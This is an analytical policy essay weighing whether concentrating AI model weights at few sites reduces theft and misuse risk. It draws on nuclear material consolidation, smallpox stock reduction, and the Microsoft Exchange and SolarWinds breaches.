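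*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) raises a broader doubt about policies that depend on a few big computing sites. It cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. At that rate, the requirement falls to a tenth in about 28 months (roughly 18 to 43 months across the interval). If so, guarding a model's weights keeps its capabilities scarce only until others can afford to train a comparable model.

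### Misuse by the people in charge

The calculations of theft leave out harm by the people who legitimately control the site. Forethought considers this the main argument against a single project. Without rival projects, fewer outside experts would be able to notice and expose wrongdoing, which could include leaders training a model to be secretly loyal to them. The remaining project would also have less need to sell its best models to stay competitive, so its leaders could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently.

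Even a small chance of this kind of misuse could outweigh the benefit of fewer thefts. Suppose again that a theft does 100 units of harm, and that five projects, each with a 2% yearly risk of theft, merge into one with the same risk. The expected loss from theft falls from 9.6 to 2 units a year. If a seizure of power would do 1,000 units of harm, the merger stops being worthwhile once it raises the yearly chance of a seizure by 0.76 percentage points. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, and the 1,000 units are partly a moral judgement about how bad a dictatorship would be.

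Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is probably bad on balance, but it says the opposite could easily be true. It hadn't modelled the comparison, and it put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, which it notes is lower than many others' estimates. A reader who thinks that this danger or the spread of weapons is much more likely could accept most of Forethought's reasoning and still prefer one project. One commenter pointed out that few people want many independent owners of other weapons of mass destruction. Hadshar agreed that some technologies shouldn't spread widely, but asked whether governments could restrict those without restricting the number of projects.

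*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, adds that enormous power may corrupt whoever holds it, so choosing trustworthy leaders at the start may not be enough. But having several projects may be a weaker safeguard than it appears, because if one government provides security for all of them, as Hadshar proposed, its officials might control the guards, clearances and networks at every site. The companies' ability to resist an abuse of power by that government would then depend on the law and on who else had access.

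In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) similarly objects that a handful of private companies now decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he proposes a research commons with the resources to compete, not openness at all costs. The commons' effect on leaks would depend on whether researchers queried the models on shared machines or downloaded the weights.

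### Sharing control without copying the weights

The number of people who control a model can differ from the number of places that hold it. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let several private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. If those companies worked through the central project's machines, the weights could stay at one site while many organisations used them. But whoever controls that site could later cut the others off. Forethought points out that competitors who hold their own models are harder to remove than rules about sharing.

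Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, proposes safeguards inside a government project. Congress would authorise a board of technical experts to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model, and a separate audit team would examine how the project managed its risks. Staff could raise concerns anonymously through a representative, and the process would have to resolve disputes, not just record them. Another team would prepare for stolen weights and for attempts by insiders to seize power. Warnings would go to the board, the audit and risk teams, and chosen officials in the executive branch. That is sensible for most dangers, but if the abuse came from the president, protection would depend on whether the board, the courts and Congress could enforce a refusal.

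Another way to divide control is to include other countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would lead the project and make daily decisions, while other countries would have real influence over a few important ones without each needing a copy of the weights. The plan assumes that the United States would accept such limits and that partners could enforce them at a site on American soil, which may not be possible. Another paper in the series suggests that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially automated AI research, and leave others unrestricted. Its author is uncertain whether developers can separate the two.

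### Sabotage and loss of service

If a rival tries to destroy a model or stop its development, extra full copies help because the rival has to disable every site that can run the model. States have long dispersed weapons for the same reason.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence based on sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In this theory, a state would hold back from trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the means as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes. A single large data centre would make this threat easier to carry out, which is a weakness for its owner, but supporters of MAIM might see it as a source of stability.

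*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that MAIM also requires projects to be secure enough to keep models from non-state groups, yet vulnerable enough for other countries to observe and sabotage them. If developers blocked cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals would be left with missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable. The same paper predicts that progress in distributed training will eventually make big data centres unnecessary. A state that feared attack would have a reason to disperse and hide its sites, which would give thieves more targets and make inspection harder.

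Critics also doubt that rivals would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not rest mainly on retaliation. A preventive attack has to come before the project succeeds, so the attacker needs to know how far along the project is. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to critics that building superintelligence would create dangerous tensions between states whether or not they adopted MAIM. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would reduce those tensions.

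Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 gave direct evidence that states will attack data centres in a war. The drones damaged three Amazon facilities, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Iran confirmed that it had targeted them. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three availability zones in Amazon's Emirati region. Availability zones are groups of data centres kept apart so that a failure in one does not stop the others. The separation gave little protection because the same enemy could reach them all, a clear case of common-cause failure.

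Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported more than six months later that over 130 services were still disrupted at the Abu Dhabi facility and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored at each. AI data centres are usually much larger, which makes them easier targets, and cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity. Emirati officials have discussed building underground and placing drone defences nearby. Ownership may also affect the danger. UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft and Google were less obvious targets because they more often leased space from local operators, and that the United States and Israel struck data centres in Tehran.

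These attacks are weaker evidence for MAIM because Iran was already at war and was retaliating, not trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that past sabotage usually happened in wartime and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how an attacker could instead interfere with suppliers, or use propaganda to stir up local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects they need.

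An operator can prepare for such a loss without keeping many working copies. The chips are harder to replace than the weights. A thief cannot use an encrypted backup whose key is stored elsewhere, and the operator can restore the model from it if it has computing power in another region. It has to arrange this in advance. After the strikes, the Emirates, which usually have strict rules about where domestic companies keep their data, let some organisations move it abroad. An operator that has to find new machines for a dangerous model during an emergency may end up running it at a site it would not have approved beforehand.

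## What gathering nuclear material and smallpox stocks into fewer places achieved

### Counting sites, not tonnes

Governments have spent decades moving the ingredients of nuclear bombs into fewer places, for much the same reasons that one site is safer than ten in the models above. A bomb needs either plutonium separated from used reactor fuel or highly enriched uranium (HEU), in which more than 20% of the atoms are uranium-235. Making either takes a large industrial plant, so a terrorist group would probably have to steal the material.

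In 2012 Bunn and Harrell estimated that these materials were in hundreds of buildings in some 32 countries. They argued that better security can lower the risk of theft from a building, but only removing the material brings that risk to zero. The gain also lasts without continued spending on guards. Each remaining site and each shipment gives another group of insiders access and gives thieves another chance to find a weak point.

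One argument for clearing sites completely is that a site with ten nuclear weapons carries nearly the same risk as one with 1,000, because even one terrorist bomb would be a catastrophe and thieves go where stealing is easiest rather than where the stock is largest. Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016) add in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* that ten tonnes of material is already more than thieves could carry away, so a building with 100 tonnes is hardly more dangerous. They therefore measure progress by the share of sites cleared rather than the weight of material removed. Similarly, once one copy of an AI model has been stolen, the theft of a second adds little harm.

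### Which sites to clear first

Clearing a site takes money and diplomatic effort, and Bunn and Harrell wanted to use both where doing so would remove the most risk. They gave the most weight to whether a site has enough material for a bomb. The simplest design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium (HEU) into another, needs at least 50 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. The Nagasaki bomb, a more difficult design, used about 6 kg of plutonium, and a similar bomb made with HEU would need roughly three times as much material. A site with less than a kilogram of HEU deserves much less attention, although thieves could combine material from several places.

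The form of the material also matters, because metal and concentrated powder are close to what a bomb-maker needs, while other forms require chemical processing first. Many rules allow weaker protection for used fuel that gives off 1 gray of radiation per hour at one metre, on the theory that the radiation keeps thieves away. Bunn and Harrell reject this, because disabling thieves during the theft would take 10 to 100 times as much radiation. Used research-reactor fuel can also still be good bomb material. If nine of every ten uranium atoms are uranium-235 at the start and the reactor splits half of those nine, 4.5 remain for each atom of the other isotope, so the uranium is still more than 80% enriched, about the same as in the Hiroshima bomb.

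They also considered how secure each site was, how capable the local thieves or terrorists were, and whether the owner might agree to give up the material. A moderately risky site with an eager owner could therefore rank higher on the list than a riskier site whose owner refused.

Critical assemblies ranked near the top on these criteria. These research reactors run at so little power that their fuel stays almost fresh for decades, and some had only modest security. Russia had about 27, including one with several tonnes of weapon-grade metal.

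Nearly all the known thefts were of powders and similar material that apparently came from plants that process uranium or plutonium in bulk, and nobody noticed the material was missing until it was seized. Yet Bunn and colleagues found in 2016 that no programme aimed to reduce the number of these plants, though several had closed for other reasons. The programmes mostly cleared research reactors. That was sensible because many of them had weak security, but it makes the long list of cleared sites poor evidence of fewer thefts.

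### The record up to 2026

By the end of 2011, 20 countries had removed all their weapons-usable nuclear material. Since 1978, more than 180 research reactors, about two-thirds of those that had used highly enriched uranium, had shut down or converted to low-enriched uranium, which cannot fuel a bomb. About twice as many had shut down as converted. Many reactors were old and had little work left, so the programmes were only partly responsible for these changes.

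The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the country's nuclear weapons complex, also leads most of the removals abroad. The table compares figures from 2012 with the latest ones. The definitions differ somewhat, and the estimates of world stocks are uncertain, especially for Russia.

| Measure | Around 2012 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that still have HEU or separated plutonium | about 32 | 24 (2026) |
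| Reactors converted or shut down under the US programme | 76 | 111 (December 2025) |
| World stock of HEU | probably over 1,400 tonnes | about 1,240 tonnes, unirradiated only (start of 2025) |
| World stock of separated plutonium | nearly 500 tonnes | about 570 tonnes (start of 2025) |

The 2012 column comes from Bunn and Harrell. The number of countries in 2026 comes from *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), a post by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also helps pay for removals. The number of reactors comes from NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), and the stocks come from *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by IPFM, an international panel of experts.

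Progress was fastest between 2009 and 2013, when US programmes helped remove more than 300 kg of material a year. The rate fell to about 140 kg a year in 2014 and 2015. According to Bunn and colleagues, 30 countries had removed all their material by March 2016. *The Final Stretch* (2020), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, counts 33 countries and Taiwan by April 2020, but only for highly enriched uranium (HEU). By March 2026, eight years had passed since a country last gave up all its civilian HEU.

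The reactor programme also fell well short of its target. In 2011 it aimed to bring the total to 200 reactors, including 11 on Russian icebreakers, by 2025, but it reached only 111. Russia probably accounts for much of the gap. In 2012 it had about half of the remaining HEU-fuelled research reactors, had converted none of them, and considered all its material already secure.

Venezuela ended the eight-year pause in May 2026. IPFM's *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026) describes a shipment of 13.5 kg of uranium in used fuel, enriched to just above 20%. By Bunn and Harrell's criteria, the material was a low priority because there was far too little for a simple bomb and it barely counted as HEU. But according to NTI, the public had not known that Venezuela had any weapons-usable material.

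Georgia had been a similar surprise. Bunn and Harrell list it among 20 cleared countries, with 1998 as the year it finished. But in December 2015 it shipped out about 2 kg more HEU, from a reactor that most outsiders thought held none. The 2012 count was therefore probably one too high, even though governments had tracked HEU for decades.

These removals barely changed the world's stocks. NNSA says it has removed or confirmed the disposition of over 7,350 kg of HEU and plutonium since 1996, equal to about 0.4% of today's stocks. Its totals have often included some 1,350 kg of HEU that Britain and Japan made harmless without American help. About 98% of HEU was in military hands in 2012, and the removals abroad were never meant to include it. If Bunn and Harrell are right to count sites, removing less than 1% of the material could still have eliminated a much larger share of the risk, but nobody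 has measured that share.

The clearest example of a benefit is Ukraine's removal of its highly enriched uranium (HEU) more than a decade ago. NTI points out that sites with bomb material could otherwise be caught up in the war with Russia. Another success is that the major producers of molybdenum-99, an isotope hospitals use in millions of scans a year, no longer use HEU, though they finished the change years after the 2015 target. Around 2000, molybdenum-99 production used 40 to 50 kg of HEU a year.

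Security at the remaining sites has not steadily improved. NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points in NTI's 2023 security index, the first fall since the index began. Consolidation lowers the total risk only if the remaining sites do not become much less secure.

### Why operators kept their uranium

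Most technical objections to converting reactors to low-enriched fuel had solutions. A converted reactor may produce slightly fewer neutrons for experiments, and it needs new fuel that can cost more. Buying new fuel is particularly unattractive for a critical assembly, whose original fuel never runs out. Bunn and Harrell thought political and organisational obstacles were often harder to overcome.

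Some countries valued their HEU for prestige or as something to bargain with. Belarus promised to give up its stock, then withdrew the promise when the United States imposed sanctions over charges of election-rigging. South Africa asked why it should surrender a small amount while the nuclear powers kept hundreds of tonnes. Site managers opposed closure, and staff feared for their jobs. Some workers, reportedly including some in Russia, earned more because they handled dangerous material.

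Money worked as an incentive only where holding the material was expensive. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the United States required such costly security that many of its sites preferred to get rid of their highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium. Bunn asked a manager at a Russian shipbuilding institute how much the site would save on security by eliminating its HEU. The manager answered "zero", because Russian rules required the same protection for a reactor with low-enriched fuel. Also, in many cases another ministry paid for the guards. In Japan, Bunn visited a reactor that had kept more than 8 kg of plutonium for years for experiments it couldn't afford. Security was so cheap that moving the plutonium to a large store elsewhere on the same nuclear site wasn't worth the trouble.

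The remedy was usually an offer tailored to the owner. Ukraine got help with a new accelerator facility for one of its physics institutes. Serbia wanted help with its nuclear waste before it would release 48 kg of HEU, and NTI paid for that help because no US agency was set up to do so. Bunn and Harrell also recommended separate teams for conversion and closure, so that reactor managers would not suspect people helping with new fuel of planning to shut their reactors down.

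A regulator could put the same financial pressure on AI companies by requiring expensive protection wherever someone holds the full weights of a dangerous model, and much less where people only query it. Companies would then have a reason to close their less secure sites, but they would give up more than most reactor owners did. In 2004, experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that the world would need only 30 to 40 of its roughly 260 research reactors in the long term. Many owners were therefore giving up reactors they hardly used, whereas a data centre serving a popular model earns money every day.

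### The risk of moving the material

Clearing a site requires at least one shipment, and material on the road lacks the layers of protection around a fixed vault. Bunn and Harrell consider weapons and material most exposed to violent attack during transport. They still favour clearing sites, because the extra risk is very brief and the benefit is permanent, as long as both the shipment and the destination have good security.

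Suppose, as an invented example, that a site has a 2% chance of a theft each year and that moving its material carries a one-time risk of 3%. If the extra material makes the destination no riskier, the risk avoided at the old site outweighs the risk of the move after about a year and a half. With two or three such moves in a row, from one temporary store to another, that would take several years.

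Routine transport is harder to justify, because its risk recurs with every shipment. When the United States takes a warhead apart at the Pantex plant in Texas, it sends the uranium part more than 1,000 miles by public road to the Y-12 complex in Tennessee. *Time to Downsize America's Bloated Nuclear Weapons Complex*, by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that campaigns for fewer nuclear sites, claims that Pantex could process these parts itself. The example shows that a country can reduce the number of sites and still have a lot of transport if each site does only one step of the work. Bunn and Harrell suggest putting connected steps in the same place, or keeping each shipment below the amount that requires the highest level of security, so that anyone who hijacks one gets little material.

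### The American weapons complex

Consolidation has gone further in the United States than in Russia. By 2012 the Department of Energy had removed all weapons-usable material from Sandia National Laboratory and 90% of it from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium from Los Alamos and the material for one of Sandia's reactors went to the Device Assembly Facility, a highly secure building in Nevada. NNSA hoped to limit its work with plutonium and HEU to a few buildings at five sites. According to Bunn and Harrell, clearing dozens of buildings and several whole sites was saving hundreds of millions of dollars a year in safety and security costs. NNSA estimated that clearing Livermore, where the last bomb-grade material was removed in 2012, saved about $40 million a year.

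The Los Alamos move followed two failed security exercises at the laboratory's Technical Area 18. In 1997, a US Army Special Forces team posing as thieves had to take more HEU than one person could carry, so they bought a garden cart from a hardware shop and wheeled the mock material out past the guards. The second failure came in 2000. NNSA announced the move in 2002, and the last weapons-grade material left in 2005, eight years after the first failure. Livermore also had weak security for years, and in 2008 it received a waiver from meeting its design basis threat.

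Y-12, by contrast, received uranium from other places. In March 2012 Bunn and Harrell described it as the only site in the complex that would process HEU. Four months later, on 28 July, three peace activists cut through the outer fence with bolt cutters, crossed an area where guards may use deadly force, and reached the building that stores the uranium. POGO estimates that the building holds about 500 tonnes, enough for more than 15,000 warheads. Some security cameras had long been broken, so guards were supposed to check alarms in person. The activists set off alarms, but the guards assumed these were false. The activists painted Bible verses on the walls and splashed the walls with blood before a guard noticed them.

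They did not enter the building or take any uranium, and armed thieves would still have had to breach its walls. Even so, security at the main store had failed at the basic task of detecting intruders. In June 2013 a woman looking for an apartment complex drove into Y-12 and past its main uranium-processing building because four guards had not checked her identification. That year the guards at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which held about 13 tonnes of plutonium, lost the mock material during an exercise.

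POGO treats all these failures as arguments for fewer sites. This makes sense for Los Alamos's Technical Area 18 and Livermore, where removing the material solved the problem, but less sense for Y-12 and Savannah River, because material removed from other sites has to be stored somewhere. In 2005, an advisory board recommended keeping all the nuclear material at a single site, an idea POGO cites with approval. A single site would have less fencing to monitor, but false alarms and broken cameras there would put all the material at risk. The United States continues to send foreign material to Y-12. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) reports that 1.7 tonnes of uranium from a closed Japanese reactor went there in March 2026, although its enrichment was too low to count as HEU.

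### Spreading weapons out to survive an attack

A country that relies on the threat of retaliation has a reason to spread its weapons across many sites, so that some survive an enemy's first strike.

Bunn and Harrell accept this argument for weapons on launchers that are ready for use, such as long-range missiles, but reject it for weapons in storage. The United States and Russia already had far fewer storage sites than they would need to protect these weapons from a nuclear strike, so closing some would give up little protection. Russia still had an estimated 48 permanent storage sites in 2012, and the world had 111 in fourteen countries.

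Pakistan's position is more difficult. It had the world's fastest-growing arsenal, already kept at a modest number of sites, and faced one of the most serious terrorist threats anywhere. Bunn and Harrell expected that the growing arsenal and fear of an Indian attack or a US seizure might lead Pakistan to use more sites. Four years later, Bunn and colleagues wrote that the number of sites may have been increasing. More sites make it harder for India or the United States to take or destroy every weapon, but they also give terrorists more insiders to recruit and more shipments to attack.

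American worries about theft can therefore make theft more likely, if they lead Pakistan to spread out its weapons to keep them from the United States. Bunn and Harrell recommend reducing tensions between Pakistan and both countries, and suggest that China, Pakistan's ally, should also press for fewer sites. A country is unlikely to concentrate its weapons while it thinks a stronger country may be planning to take them.

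### Smallpox

Smallpox virus stocks were similarly gathered into fewer places. The last natural case of the disease was in Somalia in October 1977, but dozens of laboratories still had the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO), which had led the eradication campaign, pressed them to destroy their samples or transfer them to a few official centres.

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox. She died the next month, and her mother caught the disease but survived. Parker worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. An official inquiry concluded that she had caught it from the laboratory and suspected that it had spread through a service duct, though nobody ever proved the route. WHO had already rejected the laboratory's application to become one of its official centres. As at Los Alamos, the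 danger remained after the decision to have fewer sites, until the work stopped.

By 1984 only two official repositories remained, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow, and Russia later moved its collection to a laboratory in Siberia. No known case of smallpox has occurred since Parker's and her mother's. Nobody can demonstrate as good a result for nuclear material, because a smallpox release would probably have become obvious within weeks. Fewer laboratories meant fewer chances of an accident, although better containment in the two that remained must also have helped.

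However, WHO could not check that every other sample was gone, and relied largely on what governments and laboratories told it. In July 2014, workers clearing a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. The virus in two of them could still grow. So for thirty years the official count had missed at least one site, in a country that had one of the two repositories and presumably wanted to follow the rules.

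The other official country may have broken the rules deliberately. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons organisation, said after he moved to the United States that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox virus in large quantities as a weapon. If he was right, restricting the virus to two countries did not stop one of them from misusing it.

### Uranium, viruses and weights

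Nuclear material is easier to consolidate than model weights because nobody can copy it. Removing 50 kg of highly enriched uranium from a reactor leaves 50 kg less there, and the new owner can mix it with less enriched uranium until it is useless for bombs. An operator who transfers a model to a safer site still has the original file and must delete it, along with any backups and any copies on researchers' machines. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check how much remains, but they have no equivalent measurement for leftover copies of a model.

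Bunn and colleagues note that a plant that processes tonnes of uranium each year cannot easily confirm that a few kilograms aren't missing. The AI equivalent might be a busy data centre where the weights move between thousands of chips, so one more transfer goes unnoticed. This is a reason to worry about the sites where people work with a model every day, as well as those that store it.

Smallpox is a closer comparison to an AI model than nuclear material is. One vial is enough to grow more virus and one copy of a model is the whole model, whereas a forgotten kilogram of nuclear material is usually too little for a bomb. The smallpox vials found in 2014 show that a single overlooked copy can undermine a consolidation that otherwise worked. In the example of ten sites with a 2% yearly risk each, closing nine lowers the yearly chance of a theft from 18.3% to 2%. If the operator has forgotten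 about a copy on a poorly protected machine with a 10% yearly risk, the chance after the closures is actually 11.8%. An AI company therefore needs to search for stray copies before it can claim to have only one or two sites, and preferably to keep a record of every copy from the start of training.

Smallpox is also an imperfect comparison for AI models. A thief needs only enough chips to run stolen weights, but would need a laboratory and the skill to grow a stolen virus safely. A developer also cannot recall a stolen model, whereas governments can respond to a smallpox outbreak with vaccine.

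The reactor programmes also had the advantage that low-enriched uranium could replace HEU in most civilian work, so scientists could keep using their reactors and hospitals could still get isotopes. If developers could remove a dangerous capability from a model and leave the rest intact, they could offer the safer version everywhere and keep the full one at a single site. Whether they can separate capabilities this way is uncertain, and converting reactors took decades even after engineers had found suitable fuels.

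Someone can also build a virus or an AI model instead of stealing it. Scientists have published the genetic sequence of smallpox, and in 2018 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta in Canada described building horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Guarding the two smallpox repositories cannot prevent someone from building smallpox the same way, so control now depends partly on the companies that sell DNA. Making HEU still requires a plant that is expensive and hard to hide. AI models are more like smallpox in this respect, because the falling cost of training may let other developers build an equivalent.

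## What breach records show about central and scattered computer systems

Data thieves usually copy data and leave the original behind, so computer breaches resemble the theft of model weights more closely than uranium thefts do. Many organisations have also run the same software both on one provider's machines and on thousands of customers' own machines.

### One email product run in two ways

Organisations use Microsoft Exchange for email and calendars. A customer can install it on its own servers or rent mailboxes on Exchange Online, which Microsoft runs centrally. Hackers linked to China broke into customers' own servers in 2021 and into Exchange Online in 2023.

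The 2021 attackers used several flaws that had no fix yet. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reports in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) that the attacks began as early as January. Microsoft announced the flaws on 2 March, when about 400,000 customers were at risk. More hacking groups then joined in because they had learned from the announcement where to look.

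The UK government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible for a pervasive pattern* (2021) puts the number of affected servers worldwide at more than 250,000. For the United States, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cited public reports of at least 30,000 compromised organisations, while an FBI official quoted by the US Justice Department in July 2025 gave a figure of more than 12,700 victims among 60,000 targets. The lower figure may leave out victims of the groups that joined later. One of the accused hackers has been in American custody since April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, but the charges against him remain unproven.

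In 2023, attackers used one stolen key and one flaw to break into Microsoft Exchange Online mailboxes. Exchange Online admits users who present a digital pass signed with a secret Microsoft key. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, found that the attackers had obtained a signing key from 2016 and were making their own passes. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but the flaw made it work for organisations too. The attackers could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world, but they chose their targets carefully. Their victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

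| | Customers' own servers, 2021 | Microsoft's central service, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the attack | About 400,000 customers | Essentially every mailbox |
| Known victims | At least 12,700 organisations in the United States alone | 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts worldwide |
| First known attack to discovery | One to two months, up to the public announcement | 31 days, until a customer noticed |
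| Repair | 92% of customers had installed the fix by the end of March | Microsoft cancelled the key 8 to 11 days after the customer's warning |

The central service was much quicker to repair. Once Microsoft cancelled the key, every forged pass stopped working, and the attackers almost immediately went back to phishing for users' passwords. The Cyber Safety Review Board gives both 24 June and 27 June as the date of the fix, so the table gives a range.

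In 2021, by contrast, each owner had to install the fix. If the 92% figure applies to all 400,000 customers, about 32,000 were still exposed four weeks after the announcement. The fix also did not remove the small programs that attackers had left on servers to get back in. Hundreds of these remained in the United States at the end of March. In April the Justice Department announced that a court had allowed the FBI to delete one group's programs from private companies' machines, but this did not repair the flaws.

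Federal agencies did better than many private owners because the government's cybersecurity agency could give them orders. On 3 March, it told them to install the fix or disconnect their servers. All 23 large civilian agencies that GAO examined complied. Scattered sites can therefore respond quickly if one authority can instruct them and check the results.

### Who noticed the stolen key

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the 2023 attack, because the department's security team had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the team investigated anyway. The department could run the alert only because it paid for a more expensive licence that included the necessary logs. The Commerce Department, another victim, learned of the break-in from Microsoft a week later.

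The operator of a single site for a dangerous model could similarly benefit from an outside body that sees the access logs and has its own alarms. Otherwise, if the operator's monitoring fails, there may be nobody else to notice a breach. The outside body needs logs that go back far enough to show when an attack began. Microsoft's standard logs covered 30 days, so the attack may have begun before 15 May, the earliest known date.

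Microsoft was also the only source for much of what the public knew about the attack. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation of how the thieves had obtained the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for this and told the inquiry so in November, but it didn't correct the public account until March 2024. It had investigated 46 hypotheses and still didn't know how the key was stolen.

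Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, long before the breach, but delayed. It stopped replacing consumer keys altogether that year after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage. The operator of a central system has a strong reason to avoid maintenance that might interrupt everyone's service, which can leave an old weakness in place for years.

Mergers can also bring in compromised machines. According to Microsoft, the same attackers entered its corporate network in 2021 using credentials it had given an engineer after buying the company he worked for. It believes they had compromised his device before the purchase. Microsoft suspects a connection between this breach and the stolen key but has no specific evidence for one. A project that combined several AI developers would face the same danger if it connected their computers before checking them.

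### What the comparison can and cannot prove

The central service had far fewer known victims and was repaired faster, but this doesn't prove that it was safer. The attacks used different flaws, and the attackers had different aims. In 2021 several groups broke into as many servers as they could, whereas the one group in 2023 targeted people who dealt with China. A group with the same key as the 2023 attackers and less interest in secrecy could have opened many more mailboxes. Customers also chose how to run Exchange, and those who ran their own servers may have differed in budget and skill from those who used the central service.

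The number of victims is a poor measure of harm, because one cabinet member's mailbox may be worth more to a foreign state than the mailboxes of a thousand small businesses. The detection times are also not quite comparable, because the 2021 time is measured to a public announcement, and Microsoft must have known about the flaws before that.

The inquiry provides some evidence that a central store attracts capable attackers. Google linked the 2023 group to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secrets from RSA, a security company whose login codes tens of millions of people used. The group has apparently looked for central secrets for more than a decade. But the Board also concluded that the group succeeded in 2023 because of avoidable errors. Other cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked.

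For model weights, the most important difference is what each site holds. An Exchange server held only its owner's mail, so each of the 12,700 break-ins exposed a different owner's mail. If every server had held a full copy of the same dangerous model, fixing the rest quickly would hardly have mattered after the first break-in.

Many sites can also fail through one central supplier. GAO describes how Russian intelligence put a backdoor into Orion, a SolarWinds program that organisations ran on their own networks. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received the altered updates in 2020. The attackers exploited fewer than 100 of them, including nine US federal agencies, because they wanted only the most valuable targets. They had entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, and a security firm first found signs of the campaign in November 2020.

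Those customers looked like thousands of separate sites, but they all trusted the same updates. This common-cause failure let a capable attacker choose victims from among them.

### Central decisions about many machines

Statistical studies can compare many organisations, which avoids relying on two memorable incidents. Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020), in *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, followed 504 American universities over four years to test whether breaches were less common where a central office made computing decisions than where departments made their own. The sample had 1,278 yearly observations, and a university reported two breaches in only one of them.

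Universities with central decision-making had fewer breaches. The difference was larger at universities with a more varied mix of computer systems, and largest at public universities and those that did more research. The researchers related breaches to how a university had been run beforehand, since a university may change how it manages its computers after a breach. Other statistical models gave similar results.

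The researchers' explanation is that a central office can afford specialists whom a single department can't. Maryland Smith Research's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), an account from the university where they did the work, adds that a central office can warn every department about a weakness found in one of them. Both advantages should be greater where the systems are more varied, which fits the result.

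The study still compares universities that chose their own arrangements. A well-run university might both centralise its decisions and take security seriously, so some of the apparent benefit of centralisation could come from good management. Reporting could also distort the result. A central office may find breaches that a small department would miss, which would make centralisation look worse than it is. It may also be better at keeping breaches out of the news, which would have the opposite effect.

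An earlier conference version, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (2017), also examined universities that hired outside firms to handle their security. These universities were less likely to have a breach once the researchers corrected for the fact that universities choose whether to outsource, and may do so because they know they are at risk.

These results don't measure the effect of having fewer sites. A university with central decision-making may still have machines in every building, and one that outsources its security may keep all its data on campus. The results are better evidence for putting one competent body in charge of several sites than for closing most of them. They also come from ordinary breaches, such as stolen student records, and a central office that is good at stopping criminals might do little against an intelligence service.

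### A few breaches account for most of the loss

Average breach rates can mislead because the largest breaches are so much bigger than the rest. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2010) studied publicly reported losses of personal records. They found that, for large breaches, the chance of losing at least V records falls as

P(loss ≥ V) ∝ V^(−b), with b = 0.7 ± 0.1

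A breach ten times as large is therefore about a fifth as common, since 10^(−0.7) is about 0.2. If b were 1, breaches would become rarer in exact proportion to their size, and breaches of each scale would contribute equally to the total. Because b is below 1, the biggest breaches contribute most. For a pure distribution of this kind with b at 0.7, total losses average only about 3.3 times the largest single loss, however many breaches there are. The average loss also never stabilizes, because a breach large enough to change it eventually occurs.

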